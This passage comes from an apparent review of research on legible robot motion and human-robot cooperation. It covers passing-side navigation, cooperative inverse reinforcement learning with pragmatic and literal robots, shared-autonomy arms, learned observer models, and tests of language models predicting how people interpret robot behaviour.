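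It could help explain why people preferred the adaptive controllers to the fixed-side one. Judging by the overall figure, and assuming each controller had equally many encounters, the two adaptive robots passed on the customary side a little over two thirds of the time. They also yielded to whichever side the person seemed to want. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this accommodation from legibility.

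Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, showed 166 people online four videos of a four-legged robot passing someone in a hallway. In one, the robot kept right, walked slowly and pointed its arm where it was about to go. The other three each changed one of these behaviors, so that the robot didn't keep right, walked more than twice as fast, or didn't point. Viewers ranked the robot lowest when it didn't keep right.

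This suggests that custom matters a great deal, but the robot that didn't keep right moved down the middle of a hallway only 1.5 metres wide. Viewers may have objected to how little room it left. An experiment to separate these explanations would need robots that signal early that they will pass on the unusual side and robots that move late to the customary side, all leaving the person the same amount of room.

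### What earlier methods solve

*Legible robot navigation in the proximity of moving humans*, an early study of crossing paths, observed that planners that treat people as obstacles with a fixed zone around them have trouble when the robot and the person are heading for the same spot. The later methods each deal with a different part of this problem.

*Social Momentum* plans a robot's motion around several people at once, when knowing the robot's destination does little to help them predict how everyone will get past each other. The robot estimates how each person intends to pass, combines the estimates, and moves in a way that confirms what people seem to expect. In simulations, the paths wound around each other less than those produced by common alternatives. A user study suggested that observers find such simple patterns easier to interpret.

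Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, deal with indecision. Their robot has an "opinion" z, which is positive for left, negative for right and zero when it has no preference. If someone walks straight at it and it has no bias, z changes at the rate

−d × z + u × tanh(α × z)

The first term pulls the opinion back to zero, and the second amplifies any slight leaning. The robot's attention, u, grows as the person approaches. Once u exceeds d ÷ α, the second term outweighs the first, and even the smallest leaning grows into a firm choice. In one set-up, d and α were equal, so the critical value was 1. The robot's attention would exceed this value when a person heading straight for it was about 6.3 metres away.

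In 90 head-on trials, a participant walked straight ahead, to the left or to the right, as instructed. The robot had either no bias or a bias towards one side. An unbiased robot always chose a side, even when the person ignored it, and a biased robot gave way if the person took the side it favoured. Turning by up to 45 degrees instead of 30 made the robot's path at least 4% longer on average, but generally left more room.

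The mathematics guarantees that the robot will choose a side to pass on, but not that it will keep a safe distance, and it came closest to people who ignored it. The robot also has no model of how people interpret its movements. An early, firm turn may well be legible, but Cathcart and colleagues didn't test what people understood from it. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) extends the approach to several robots in a narrow corridor.

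A robot should also stop signalling which side it will pass on once that side is clear. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, treat passing on the left, passing on the right and colliding as three goals that move with the other person. Their planner maximises legibility almost exclusively while the two sides are equally probable. It shifts towards predictability as one side becomes more probable, and pursues only predictability once the gap reaches 50 percentage points. A designer can give the customary side a higher prior probability.

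In simulated head-on encounters, this robot travelled 25 cm further than necessary and Social Momentum travelled 20 cm further. When the robot and the person were not on a collision course, the figures were 9 cm and 14 cm, so this robot took a shorter detour when there was little to clarify. Bastarache and colleagues tested it only in simulation. *Learning Human-Aware Strategies for Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation* (2025), a thesis from the same university, trains a robot with separate rewards for legibility and predictability.

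## A robot that is still learning what its partner wants

A woman is cooking with a robot. She knows whether she wants tomato soup or a sandwich, but the robot has to work it out from what she does. If she thinks it has misunderstood, she will try to correct it, so her next move depends partly on what she thinks the robot believes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game. In the general game between a robot and a person, each player has a separate objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), both receive the same reward:

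R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a belief about θ and updates it after each of the person's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, that together earn the most reward on average.

This reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though it has no term for either. A robot that knows θ is more useful to her, and the robot earns reward only by giving her what she wants.

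Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it treats the robot as a passive observer of an expert who acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers could learn to want coffee from watching someone make her morning coffee, when it should learn to make coffee for her. CIRL avoids this because the reward is always the human's. Second, an expert who performs a task efficiently may not teach the robot well.

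### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Dragan compares experts with coaches. A gymnastics coach teaching a move simplifies and exaggerates it rather than performing it as she would at the Olympics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the difference with a robot that helps someone make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

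Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple is worth 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is best for her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

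The robot in this example expects its partner to act as if she were alone, but she does better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well but are not strictly optimal.

They also simulated a person who steered a robot around a map for a while before the robot took over. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive one visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. It learned best when it expected its teacher to be moderately efficient. A robot that expects perfect efficiency can't distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same best path. But the simulated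 teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real users do.

### A choice of first ingredient

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses two terms for this kind of cooperation. A person's behaviour is pedagogic if she chooses her actions partly to show the robot her objective. A robot is pragmatic if it expects this and interprets her actions as deliberate hints. A literal robot, such as one that uses standard IRL, assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone.

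*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives a cooking example. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread. Soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Someone working alone could start soup with any of its three ingredients, or a sandwich with either of its two. If she picks at random, she starts with bread a third of the time when she wants soup and half the time when she wants a sandwich.

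Suppose the robot is initially 70% sure that she wants soup and has to commit to a recipe after her first move. She picks bread. For a literal robot, the products in Bayes' rule are 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.233 for soup and 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 for a sandwich, so it is still 61% sure that she wants soup, and it makes soup. Meat would have had the same effect, and tomatoes would have made the robot certain of soup. If she wants a sandwich, no ingredient she could pick will get the robot to make one.

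A pragmatic robot reasons that if its partner wanted soup, she would have picked tomatoes, because no other ingredient would make that clear. She picked bread, so the robot concludes that she wants a sandwich.

The table shows how often each pair makes the right meal, if 70% of people do want soup.

| Person | Robot | Right meal if she wants soup | Right meal if she wants a sandwich | Right meal overall |
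|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches | Literal | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone | Literal | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone | Pragmatic | 33% | 100% | 53% |

In Malik and colleagues' full game, both partners can add an ingredient or do nothing at every step. In the optimal solution, the person picks tomatoes first if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were alone, but the robot knows that she would have picked tomatoes for soup, so it can infer that she wants a sandwich.

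Fisac and colleagues describe a case in which a robot wrongly thinks that a person wants salad when she wants soup. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but never works out what she wants.

They also simulated games with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one.

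| Simulated person | Standard IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Nearly rational, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In Malik and colleagues' own comparison, the CIRL pair always cooked the right recipe, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. Both comparisons change the person's behavior as well as the robot's, since the person teaches only in the CIRL games. The gain therefore can't be credited to the robot alone, and a designer who installs a pragmatic robot doesn't control whether the person teaches.

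### When nobody is hinting

The last row of the first table shows what happens when a person doesn't realise that the robot is learning, or doesn't think about it. She wants soup and happens to start with bread. The pragmatic robot wrongly assumes that she chose bread to show it what she wants, so it makes a sandwich. It is also certain that she wants a sandwich, whereas the literal robot had some doubt.

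Malik and colleagues tested this in simulation with robots trained for CIRL. If the simulated person taught, the pair cooked the right recipe out of four more than 90% of the time, even when her choices were noisy. If she acted as though alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was perfectly rational and about 40% when she wasn't. These figures are close to what standard IRL achieved in Fisac and colleagues' games, so much of CIRL's advantage seems to disappear when the person doesn't teach.

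Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: treating a teacher literally, or treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. They proved that in any game with a shared reward, the four pairs always rank in the order of the rows in the table, apart from ties. The proof has three steps:

- With a teacher, a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because its policy is by definition the best response to a teacher.
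- With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who acts alone, because teaching means improving on that behaviour.
- With someone who acts alone, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because its policy is the best response to her.

A literal robot is therefore the safer choice if the designer has no idea whether people will teach. If people usually do, the pragmatic robot is the better choice. Milli and Dragan checked this against demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Participants moved around a grid with tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants only tried to score well, while others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also earn the learner's points. Literal and pragmatic robots then had to infer which colours were safe.

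The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. This may be partly because not everyone taught the way the teaching model assumes. That model fitted only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Participants also thought they were teaching another person, and might teach a robot differently.

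A more accurate model of how people behave may not help. In an example adapted from Milli and Dragan, three people want soup and six want a sandwich. One of the three and two of the six start with bread, so an accurate model gives bread a probability of one third for either meal. If the robot wrongly assumes that both meals are equally popular, it can't infer anything from a person's choice of bread. Suppose a less accurate model raises the probability of starting with bread to two thirds for people who want a sandwich, but leaves it at one third for soup. The robot is then 67% sure that someone who picks bread wants a sandwich, which is correct because two of the three people who picked bread did. The model's error cancels out the robot's mistaken belief about which meal is more popular. Errors can interact in this way, but the example gives no general reason to prefer a less accurate model.

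Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that when a teacher and a learner each reason fully about the other, a small enough difference in their starting assumptions only slightly changes what the learner concludes. Models that stop after one or two rounds of this reasoning, as most in robotics do, are more sensitive to such differences. But the difference between a person who is teaching and one who isn't may be too large for the result to apply.

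Two partners can misunderstand each other's signals even when both want to cooperate. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who has a red button and a blue button and wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. The person could use either button to ask for the red object, and both codes work equally well as long as the partners expect the same one. People tend to settle on the obvious code, so a robot would need to know which one they find obvious.

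### A robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend pragmatic robots on different grounds in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They point out that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it, as happened to the woman who wanted a sandwich.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and have two more to place. A squat shape needs both blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. A block at the side is the only right move for the squat shape, but one of two right moves for the tall one. If the robot initially gives the squat shape a 20% chance, seeing a block at the side raises this only to

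0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts hers on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. If the robot initially thinks the probability that she wants the squat shape is below one third, she can't get that shape, however rational the robot thinks she is.

A pragmatic robot first predicts how a teacher would teach a slightly noisy literal robot. Suppose each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If the teacher wants the tall shape, she can expect 1.76 points from placing a block on top and 1.32 from placing one at the side, because a block on top makes the literal robot certain that she wants the tall shape. If she wants the squat shape, she can expect 0.68 points from a block at the side and −0.24 from one on top. She would therefore place a block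 on top for the tall shape and at the side for the squat one, and the pragmatic robot interprets her move that way.

These hints don't make the person's plan any worse, because someone who wants the tall shape does just as well by starting with the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each objective has its own best hint and giving that hint doesn't make the plan worse. The simplified kitchen meets these conditions. When a task meets them, the calculation takes about as long as planning for a known objective. Their method can check whether a task qualifies, but it can't yet handle tasks in which one action is the best hint for several objectives.

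They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is wrong. But Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds. In the kitchen, the pragmatic robot gives everyone a way to get a sandwich, but it also serves sandwiches to two thirds of the people who want soup and aren't thinking about hints. Someone who cooks with the robot every day might soon learn to start with tomatoes, while a visitor would not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test their method with people, and Malik and colleagues ran only a very preliminary pilot, with encouraging results.

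### Letting the user see the robot's guess

Everything so far assumes the person knows what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues admit she can't observe this directly, but assume she can work it out from the robot's behaviour. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick. The arm tries to make its belief easier to work out by moving in a way that distinguishes the goal it has inferred from the closest alternative.

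The robot reads the user literally and infers the goal from how they push the stick. It then blends its own movement with the user's. The user's share of control is

0.6 − 0.4 × confidence factor × closeness factor

The confidence factor is zero until the robot is 60% sure of the goal, then rises steadily to 1 at complete certainty. The closeness factor rises from 0 to 1 as the arm nears the goal. If the robot is 90% sure and halfway through the approach, the factors are 0.75 and 0.5, and the user's share of control is 0.45. That share can fall as low as 0.2, unless the user lets go of the stick, in which case the robot takes over completely.

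In the simulation, legible movement let people name the robot's inferred goal far more often. Asked whether the robot had understood what they wanted, people said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with a moderate weight on legibility, and 99% with a high one. Some who said no after ordinary assistance may have been unable to tell. Legible assistance cut people's steering effort by 47%, a larger reduction than on the real arm. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.9 out of 10 with ordinary assistance to 6.7 with the moderate weight and 8.4 with the high one. On the real arm, they rose from 5.1 to 8.3.

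The users stopped pushing, apparently because they saw that the robot had understood their goal, so the robot's belief changed what they did next. But if the robot were sure of the wrong goal, a user's corrections near that goal might determine only a fifth of the movement.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Movement can show which goal a robot has inferred, but it is less suited to showing what the robot is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot say what it is unsure about. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

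The mathematics shows why more of the same demonstrations won't help. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(path | θ) ∝ exp(β₁ × θ₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × θ₂ × feature₂ + …)

Her behaviour depends only on the product of β and θ. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 5) but gives it little attention (β = 0.1) behaves exactly like someone who cares little (θ = 0.5) and gives it full attention (β = 1).

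The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It uses simulations to estimate how much each feature usually varies when people attend to it and when they don't, and a language model to remove features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take this distance into account. When it learns from all the demonstrations, it gives the laptop distance a high β in the new ones and a low β in the old ones.

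Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them to care about four things: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, avoiding the laptop, and avoiding other people. Each participant gave extra demonstrations after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature.

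Only the explanation improved the learned reward. On a scale from the worst available path to the best, the score rose by 0.021 after an explanation, but fell by 0.018 after an unguided request and by 0.016 after the person watched the robot. The differences are significant but small, and they depend on how the robot weights the demonstrations. Without the special weights, the score fell by 0.017 even with an explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

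Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot knowing what the new demonstrations are about. A pragmatic robot has to guess whether a person is trying to tell it something, but a robot that has just asked about the laptop has much better reason to interpret the person's next movement as an answer. People's own accounts support this. After an explanation, most said they had emphasised the named feature, while those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

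The explanation didn't reduce people's workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five chose the explanation, five chose watching the robot, and two chose no guidance. One person who liked watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start afresh. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance, so only the simulations tested whether it can find the gap by itself. Everyone had been told to care about the laptop, so the study didn't include anyone who was indifferent to it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters.

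### Does clarity need its own term?

The legible joystick assistant's objective includes a separate term for clarity, with a weight that someone has to set. CIRL has no such term, so any communication comes from maximising the shared reward. Dragan would prefer the CIRL approach, although her group's planners have mostly used a separate clarity term.

One reason to leave the term out is that the shared reward already determines when a detour is worthwhile, as the cart's ordinary costs did when a porter was opening the doors. A separate term keeps rewarding clarity after it has stopped being useful. Even after a user sees that the arm has inferred the goal and lets go of the joystick, the arm still favours movements that distinguish that goal from the alternative. This may account for some of the extra time that legible reaches took.

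The weight is also hard to choose. The researchers used 5 and 10 in the simulation but 1 on the real arm. The weight balances the term against a distance, so a weight that works for pixels on a screen is little help in choosing one for centimetres on a table.

The main argument for a separate term is that it saves computation. To solve a CIRL game in the original way, a planner must evaluate every way of assigning one of the person's actions to each thing she might want. With two ingredients, each partner has three actions: one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. If the person might want either of two recipes, there are 3² = 9 assignments, which combine with the robot's three actions to give 27 possibilities at each step. With six recipes, there are 2,187.

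Malik and colleagues found a shortcut that relies on the person knowing what she wants. For any plan the robot might follow, the planner can calculate her best move directly and ignore all the other codes. This leaves three possibilities per step, however many recipes there are. The shortcut also lets the planner model the person as noisy instead of perfectly rational. With three recipes, the time to find an exact solution fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one handled six in 0.31 seconds. But adding a third ingredient raised the new method's time to five seconds, and a kitchen has far more than three ingredients. Fisac and colleagues note that such problems remain intractable in general. The joystick assistant, by contrast, only has to score a set of possible directions, which it can do 30 times a second.

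The shared reward alone also won't make a robot show what it has inferred. In CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, both partners know the robot's initial belief and see everything that happens afterwards, so the person can always calculate what the robot believes. Solving this game perfectly will therefore produce a person who teaches, but never a robot that moves legibly to reveal its belief. For that to emerge, the game would have to include the person's uncertainty about the robot's belief, and the robot would have to track what she thinks it believes. This would add to a calculation that is already computationally demanding. The faster solution for blocks doesn't avoid the problem, because it also assumes that the person can calculate the robot's belief.

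A separate reward term for clarity may also be safer when the robot is wrong about the goal. A robot that is sure of the wrong goal will calculate that the user has nothing to correct, so the shared reward, as the robot understands it, gives it no reason to make correction easy. A fixed reward for clarity still makes the mistake visible. None of these studies compares the two approaches with real people on the same task. A good first test would use a robot that is confident in the wrong goal.

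## Learning what observers infer instead of assuming it

Most of the observer models so far are formulas that researchers wrote by hand and still use routinely. In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald measured legibility with essentially the 2013 formula, using path length as the cost. Such a formula can be wrong about what people see as well as what they expect, and errors about what they see are easier to correct.

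### Two bottles, one behind the other

The arm's legibility score assumes that the observer always knows exactly where the hand is. But people see the hand from one place, and sometimes something blocks their view. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) gives the planner the person's viewpoint. The planner projects the path and the goals onto a flat image, as a camera at the person's eyes would, and calculates costs and probabilities within that image.

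The two bottles are again at (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the hand starts at (0, 0) with the right-hand bottle as its target. If the person stands to the left of the tabletop, the right-hand bottle is directly behind the left-hand one. When her eyes are level with the tabletop, the bottles overlap and no movement can favour either of them. When she looks down at an angle of 30 degrees, the far bottle appears slightly higher than the near one. The table of results shows her belief that the far bottle is the target, with path length as the cost and perspective ignored.

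| Position of the hand | Seen from above | Seen from the left, at table height | Seen from the left, looking down at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the way along the straight path | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| The same, but 0.67 further to the right | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| The same, but 0.67 higher | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The swing to the right, which works well from above, is barely noticeable from the side. Raising the hand lengthens the path about as much and makes the robot's target slightly clearer to this person, because the far bottle is higher in her view. A better viewpoint would help her more than any movement in the table. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that their model could also be used to find the best viewpoint for a given motion. That could help someone who operates a robot through a camera.

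The planner also allows for objects that hide the hand. The modelled observer knows how long the hand has been out of sight and estimates where it probably is. Nothing the hand does behind the obstacle can change her belief, so exaggerating the motion there would not help. The planner therefore chooses a nearly straight path through the hidden part and puts the detour where she can see it.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with paths of equal cost and duration. Among 94 people who watched a dot pass behind a screen with a small window, those who saw a path that used the window guessed the dot's goal significantly better (p = 0.010). Planning for a side view also helped (p = 0.040, 196 people). But the dot rose to suggest the far goal and then had to come down again, and several people thought it was changing its mind.

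With a simulated arm, people guessed right 44% of the time when the planner allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it assumed an omniscient observer. There seem to have been two bottles, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The ordinary legible path therefore misled people from these angles, and the corrected one only brought them back to roughly chance. The researchers accept that an arm's movement may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest that the robot also use its head and torso.

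### Training a model on guesses

A better viewpoint doesn't help if people disagree about what an efficient movement looks like, as they did about HERB. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposed learning the observer model from data that researchers already collect. Researchers usually test a planner by showing people part of a movement and asking which goal the robot is heading for. The share of people who choose each goal can also serve as a training label.

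SLOT-V takes a path and a list of possible goals. A small neural network, V, assigns a value to each position on the path relative to one goal. The system adds these values up to get a score for that goal, does the same for the others, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(goal | path) = exp(score of that goal) ÷ Σ exp(score of each possible goal)

Suppose ten people watch half of a robot's reach, and seven guess that its target is the red cube, two the green and one the blue. The labels are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ label × log(predicted probability). If SLOT-V predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the cross-entropy is 0.99. It would be lowest, at 0.80, if the predictions matched the labels, so training adjusts V to bring them closer.

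Because V evaluates one goal at a time and measures positions from that goal, SLOT-V can handle new layouts and new numbers of goals. The researchers trained it on up to 100,000 random paths of a simulated arm in scenes with two, three, five or six cubes, then tested it on scenes with four or eight.

The labels came from four existing formulas, not from people's guesses, and the aim was to test whether SLOT-V could imitate each formula.

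| Formula that supplied the labels | SLOT-V's accuracy with new numbers of cubes | Accuracy of a rival learning method, T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score | 92% | 75% |
| The same score from the observer's viewpoint | 89% | 80% |
| EffDist, based on relative distances to the goals | 99.6% | 77% |
| FastApp, based on distance to the true goal | 95% | 86% |

SLOT-V recovered the viewpoint formula fairly well without being given the observer's position. This shows that SLOT-V can represent several hand-written models, but not that people's inferences resemble any of them.

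The learned model needed about 10,000 different examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues say is too many for people to label. If 80 people had to judge each example, the robot's designer would need 800,000 guesses. One guess per example would also work in principle, but the labels would be much noisier. Where safety matters, the researchers suggest the less demanding option of keeping an explicit formula and learning only some of its parameters. This would also make it easier to prove that the robot behaves safely, but the formula could still have the wrong form.

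### A dial for expressiveness

Diffusion models are neural networks that gradually turn random noise into realistic images or, in this case, movements. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* uses them to let a designer set how clearly a movement reveals its goal, from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible.

The researchers generated many curved paths to each goal and ranked them by a legibility score. They rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1 and trained one diffusion model to generate a rough path for any requested rank. A second model turns the rough path into commands for the arm.

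The scores come from another hand-written observer, who thinks a goal is more likely the closer the hand is to it:

P(goal | position) ∝ exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

In the two-bottle example, if σ is 1, this gives odds of e^(2x) in favour of the right-hand bottle, where x is the hand's distance to the right of the centre line. Dragan and Srinivasa's squared-speed cost gave the same odds. The diffusion models therefore learn to produce legible movements, but they learn nothing new about what people infer. There is no explicit cap on exaggeration, but the generated curves stay within set bounds, which partly replaces the trust region.

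In simulations where the arm reached for one of two blocks, it always got to the correct one. With the dial at 1, the method scored about as well as the earlier Legibility Diffuser. For one block in the three-dimensional test, the two scored 3.88 and 3.85 on a measure of how far the hand stays from the wrong block, compared with 3.05 for a diffusion model that ignored legibility. Legibility also rose smoothly as the researchers turned up the dial. But they measured it with formulas, including the one used for the training labels, and have not yet tested the method with people, as they plan to do.

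*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous a scene is. The dial has a related weakness. A setting of 0.5 means the path is more legible than three quarters of the generated paths to the same goal. That could be much clearer than an average path when the blocks are close together, but when they are far apart, nearly every path is clear and the setting may make little difference. A setting of 0 is the middle of the ranking, which may not be the path people expect, although the researchers describe it as the most predictable setting.

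### Ten formulas and the same movements

Researchers usually test a new formula by comparing its best path with a rival's, so comparing ten formulas in pairs would take 45 experiments. To reduce the number of experiments, the SLOT-V researchers Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, collected people's guesses about a fixed set of movements that none of the formulas had generated. They then checked whether each formula ranked the movements in the same order as how often people guessed correctly.

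Researchers filmed a real arm making eight different reaches towards one of three objects. Each of 640 people saw one reach in four clips, which showed the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it. For most formulas, the correlation with people's success rates was only around 0.5. The formula with the highest correlation used people's guesses to compute its score, so it already had the data it was meant to predict. Of the rest, the researchers recommend a formula from Bodden and colleagues that checks whether the hand is moving in the direction of the goal. SLOT-V in its published form couldn't learn this rule, because it adds up values for positions and would give a movement the same score if it were played backwards.

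A correlation of 0.5 is weaker support than it sounds. People generally guessed better as they saw more of a reach, so ranking the clips by duration alone would probably also have worked fairly well. Several formulas had negative correlations because they penalize path length and so gave lower scores to the longer, clearer clips.

In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed right, but most of the formulas don't account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa's score wrongly rated the straighter reach as more legible, and the viewpoint-based version made part of the same error. With only two reaches, a formula that ignores the angle can only get their order right or wrong, so this single error doesn't show how well the score works in general. Wallkotter and colleagues also note that they didn't tune any of the formulas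 and that some were designed for other settings.

### Does exaggeration help at all?

People who want to be understood don't necessarily exaggerate their movements. For *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles that stood 5 cm apart. When asked to show an observer which bottle they wanted, participants took longer to reach for it (750 milliseconds instead of 650) and fully opened their hand earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the far bottle from above. Hardly anyone swung their hand noticeably wide, except in a few awkward layouts. In the pilot study, the two people who did exaggerate strongly already knew about the research on legible robots.

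The researchers then gave a simulated arm every combination of these cues. Thirty people watched 96 videos each and stopped them when they could tell which object the arm was reaching for. The table shows the average share of the video they watched. A wrong guess counted as watching the whole video.

| Cues in the arm's movement | Share of the video watched |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Exaggeration | 63% |
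| Changed grip | 52% |
| Slower movement | 50% |
| Exaggeration and changed grip | 49% |
| Slower movement and changed grip | 46% |
| All four, including opening the hand early | 44% |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse. Combined with a changed grip, it did no harm and may have helped a little. The advantage of slower movement is partly an artefact, because someone who needs half a second to react uses up a smaller share of a longer video. The statistical tests treat about 2,900 answers as independent even though they came from only 30 people, but the harm from exaggeration alone is large enough to take seriously.

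Kebüde and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. In one, straight movements conveyed intent better than curved movements of the kind that Dragan and Srinivasa call legible. The other, by Bodden and colleagues, compared all these types of movement and found that none was best. Simple and straight movements could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

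There is a good case for exaggeration, and Kebüde and colleagues make much of it themselves. Their viewers saw everything from one angle, on a screen that conveyed depth poorly, and the arm only exaggerated horizontally, away from the wrong object. In one of the three layouts, one object stood directly in front of the other, so the exaggeration would have been hard to see. The viewpoint studies show that exaggeration in the wrong direction can mislead people, and that a planner can correct for some of this. The exaggerated path also came from one participant's movements rather than an optimiser. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* cites studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety.

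These results are compatible if exaggeration helps only when people can see it and it makes the goals easier to tell apart from where they stand. A designer who knows where people will stand can plan for that. Otherwise, a distinctive grip may work better, and another advantage is that people used one without prompting.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A robot could also use a language model to predict how a plan will look to the person watching. This would need no new data from people, and could account for things that are hard to put in a formula, such as what a restaurant customer knows about robots.

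Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo could predict how people interpret a robot's behaviour. They described 20 situations, including one in which a Fetch robot tucks its arm before moving, and asked the models whether an observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately obscure. They also asked 100 people the same questions. GPT-4's answers closely matched people's, and people mostly agreed with its explanations.

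The researchers then altered the prompts. When they added an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", GPT-4 did worse on all four kinds of behaviour. When they stated that the observer couldn't see the robot, the right answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. Its answers also varied when they asked the same question ten times, although the results they highlight used the most random setting available, which makes inconsistency much more likely.

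People coped better with the same changes, at least in the one situation the researchers tested. Twenty people watched a video of a real Fetch robot pick up a block and move left, towards one of two destinations. 90% found the movement legible, and 85% still did when the robot wore a label too small to read. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 with image input reported that it couldn't see the blurred robot, but still got the question about legibility wrong.

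These models are now long out of date. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that newer models trained to reason step by step cope consistently better with altered prompts and tasks. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. This distinction may not matter much for a robot that only needs to predict well what someone will think.

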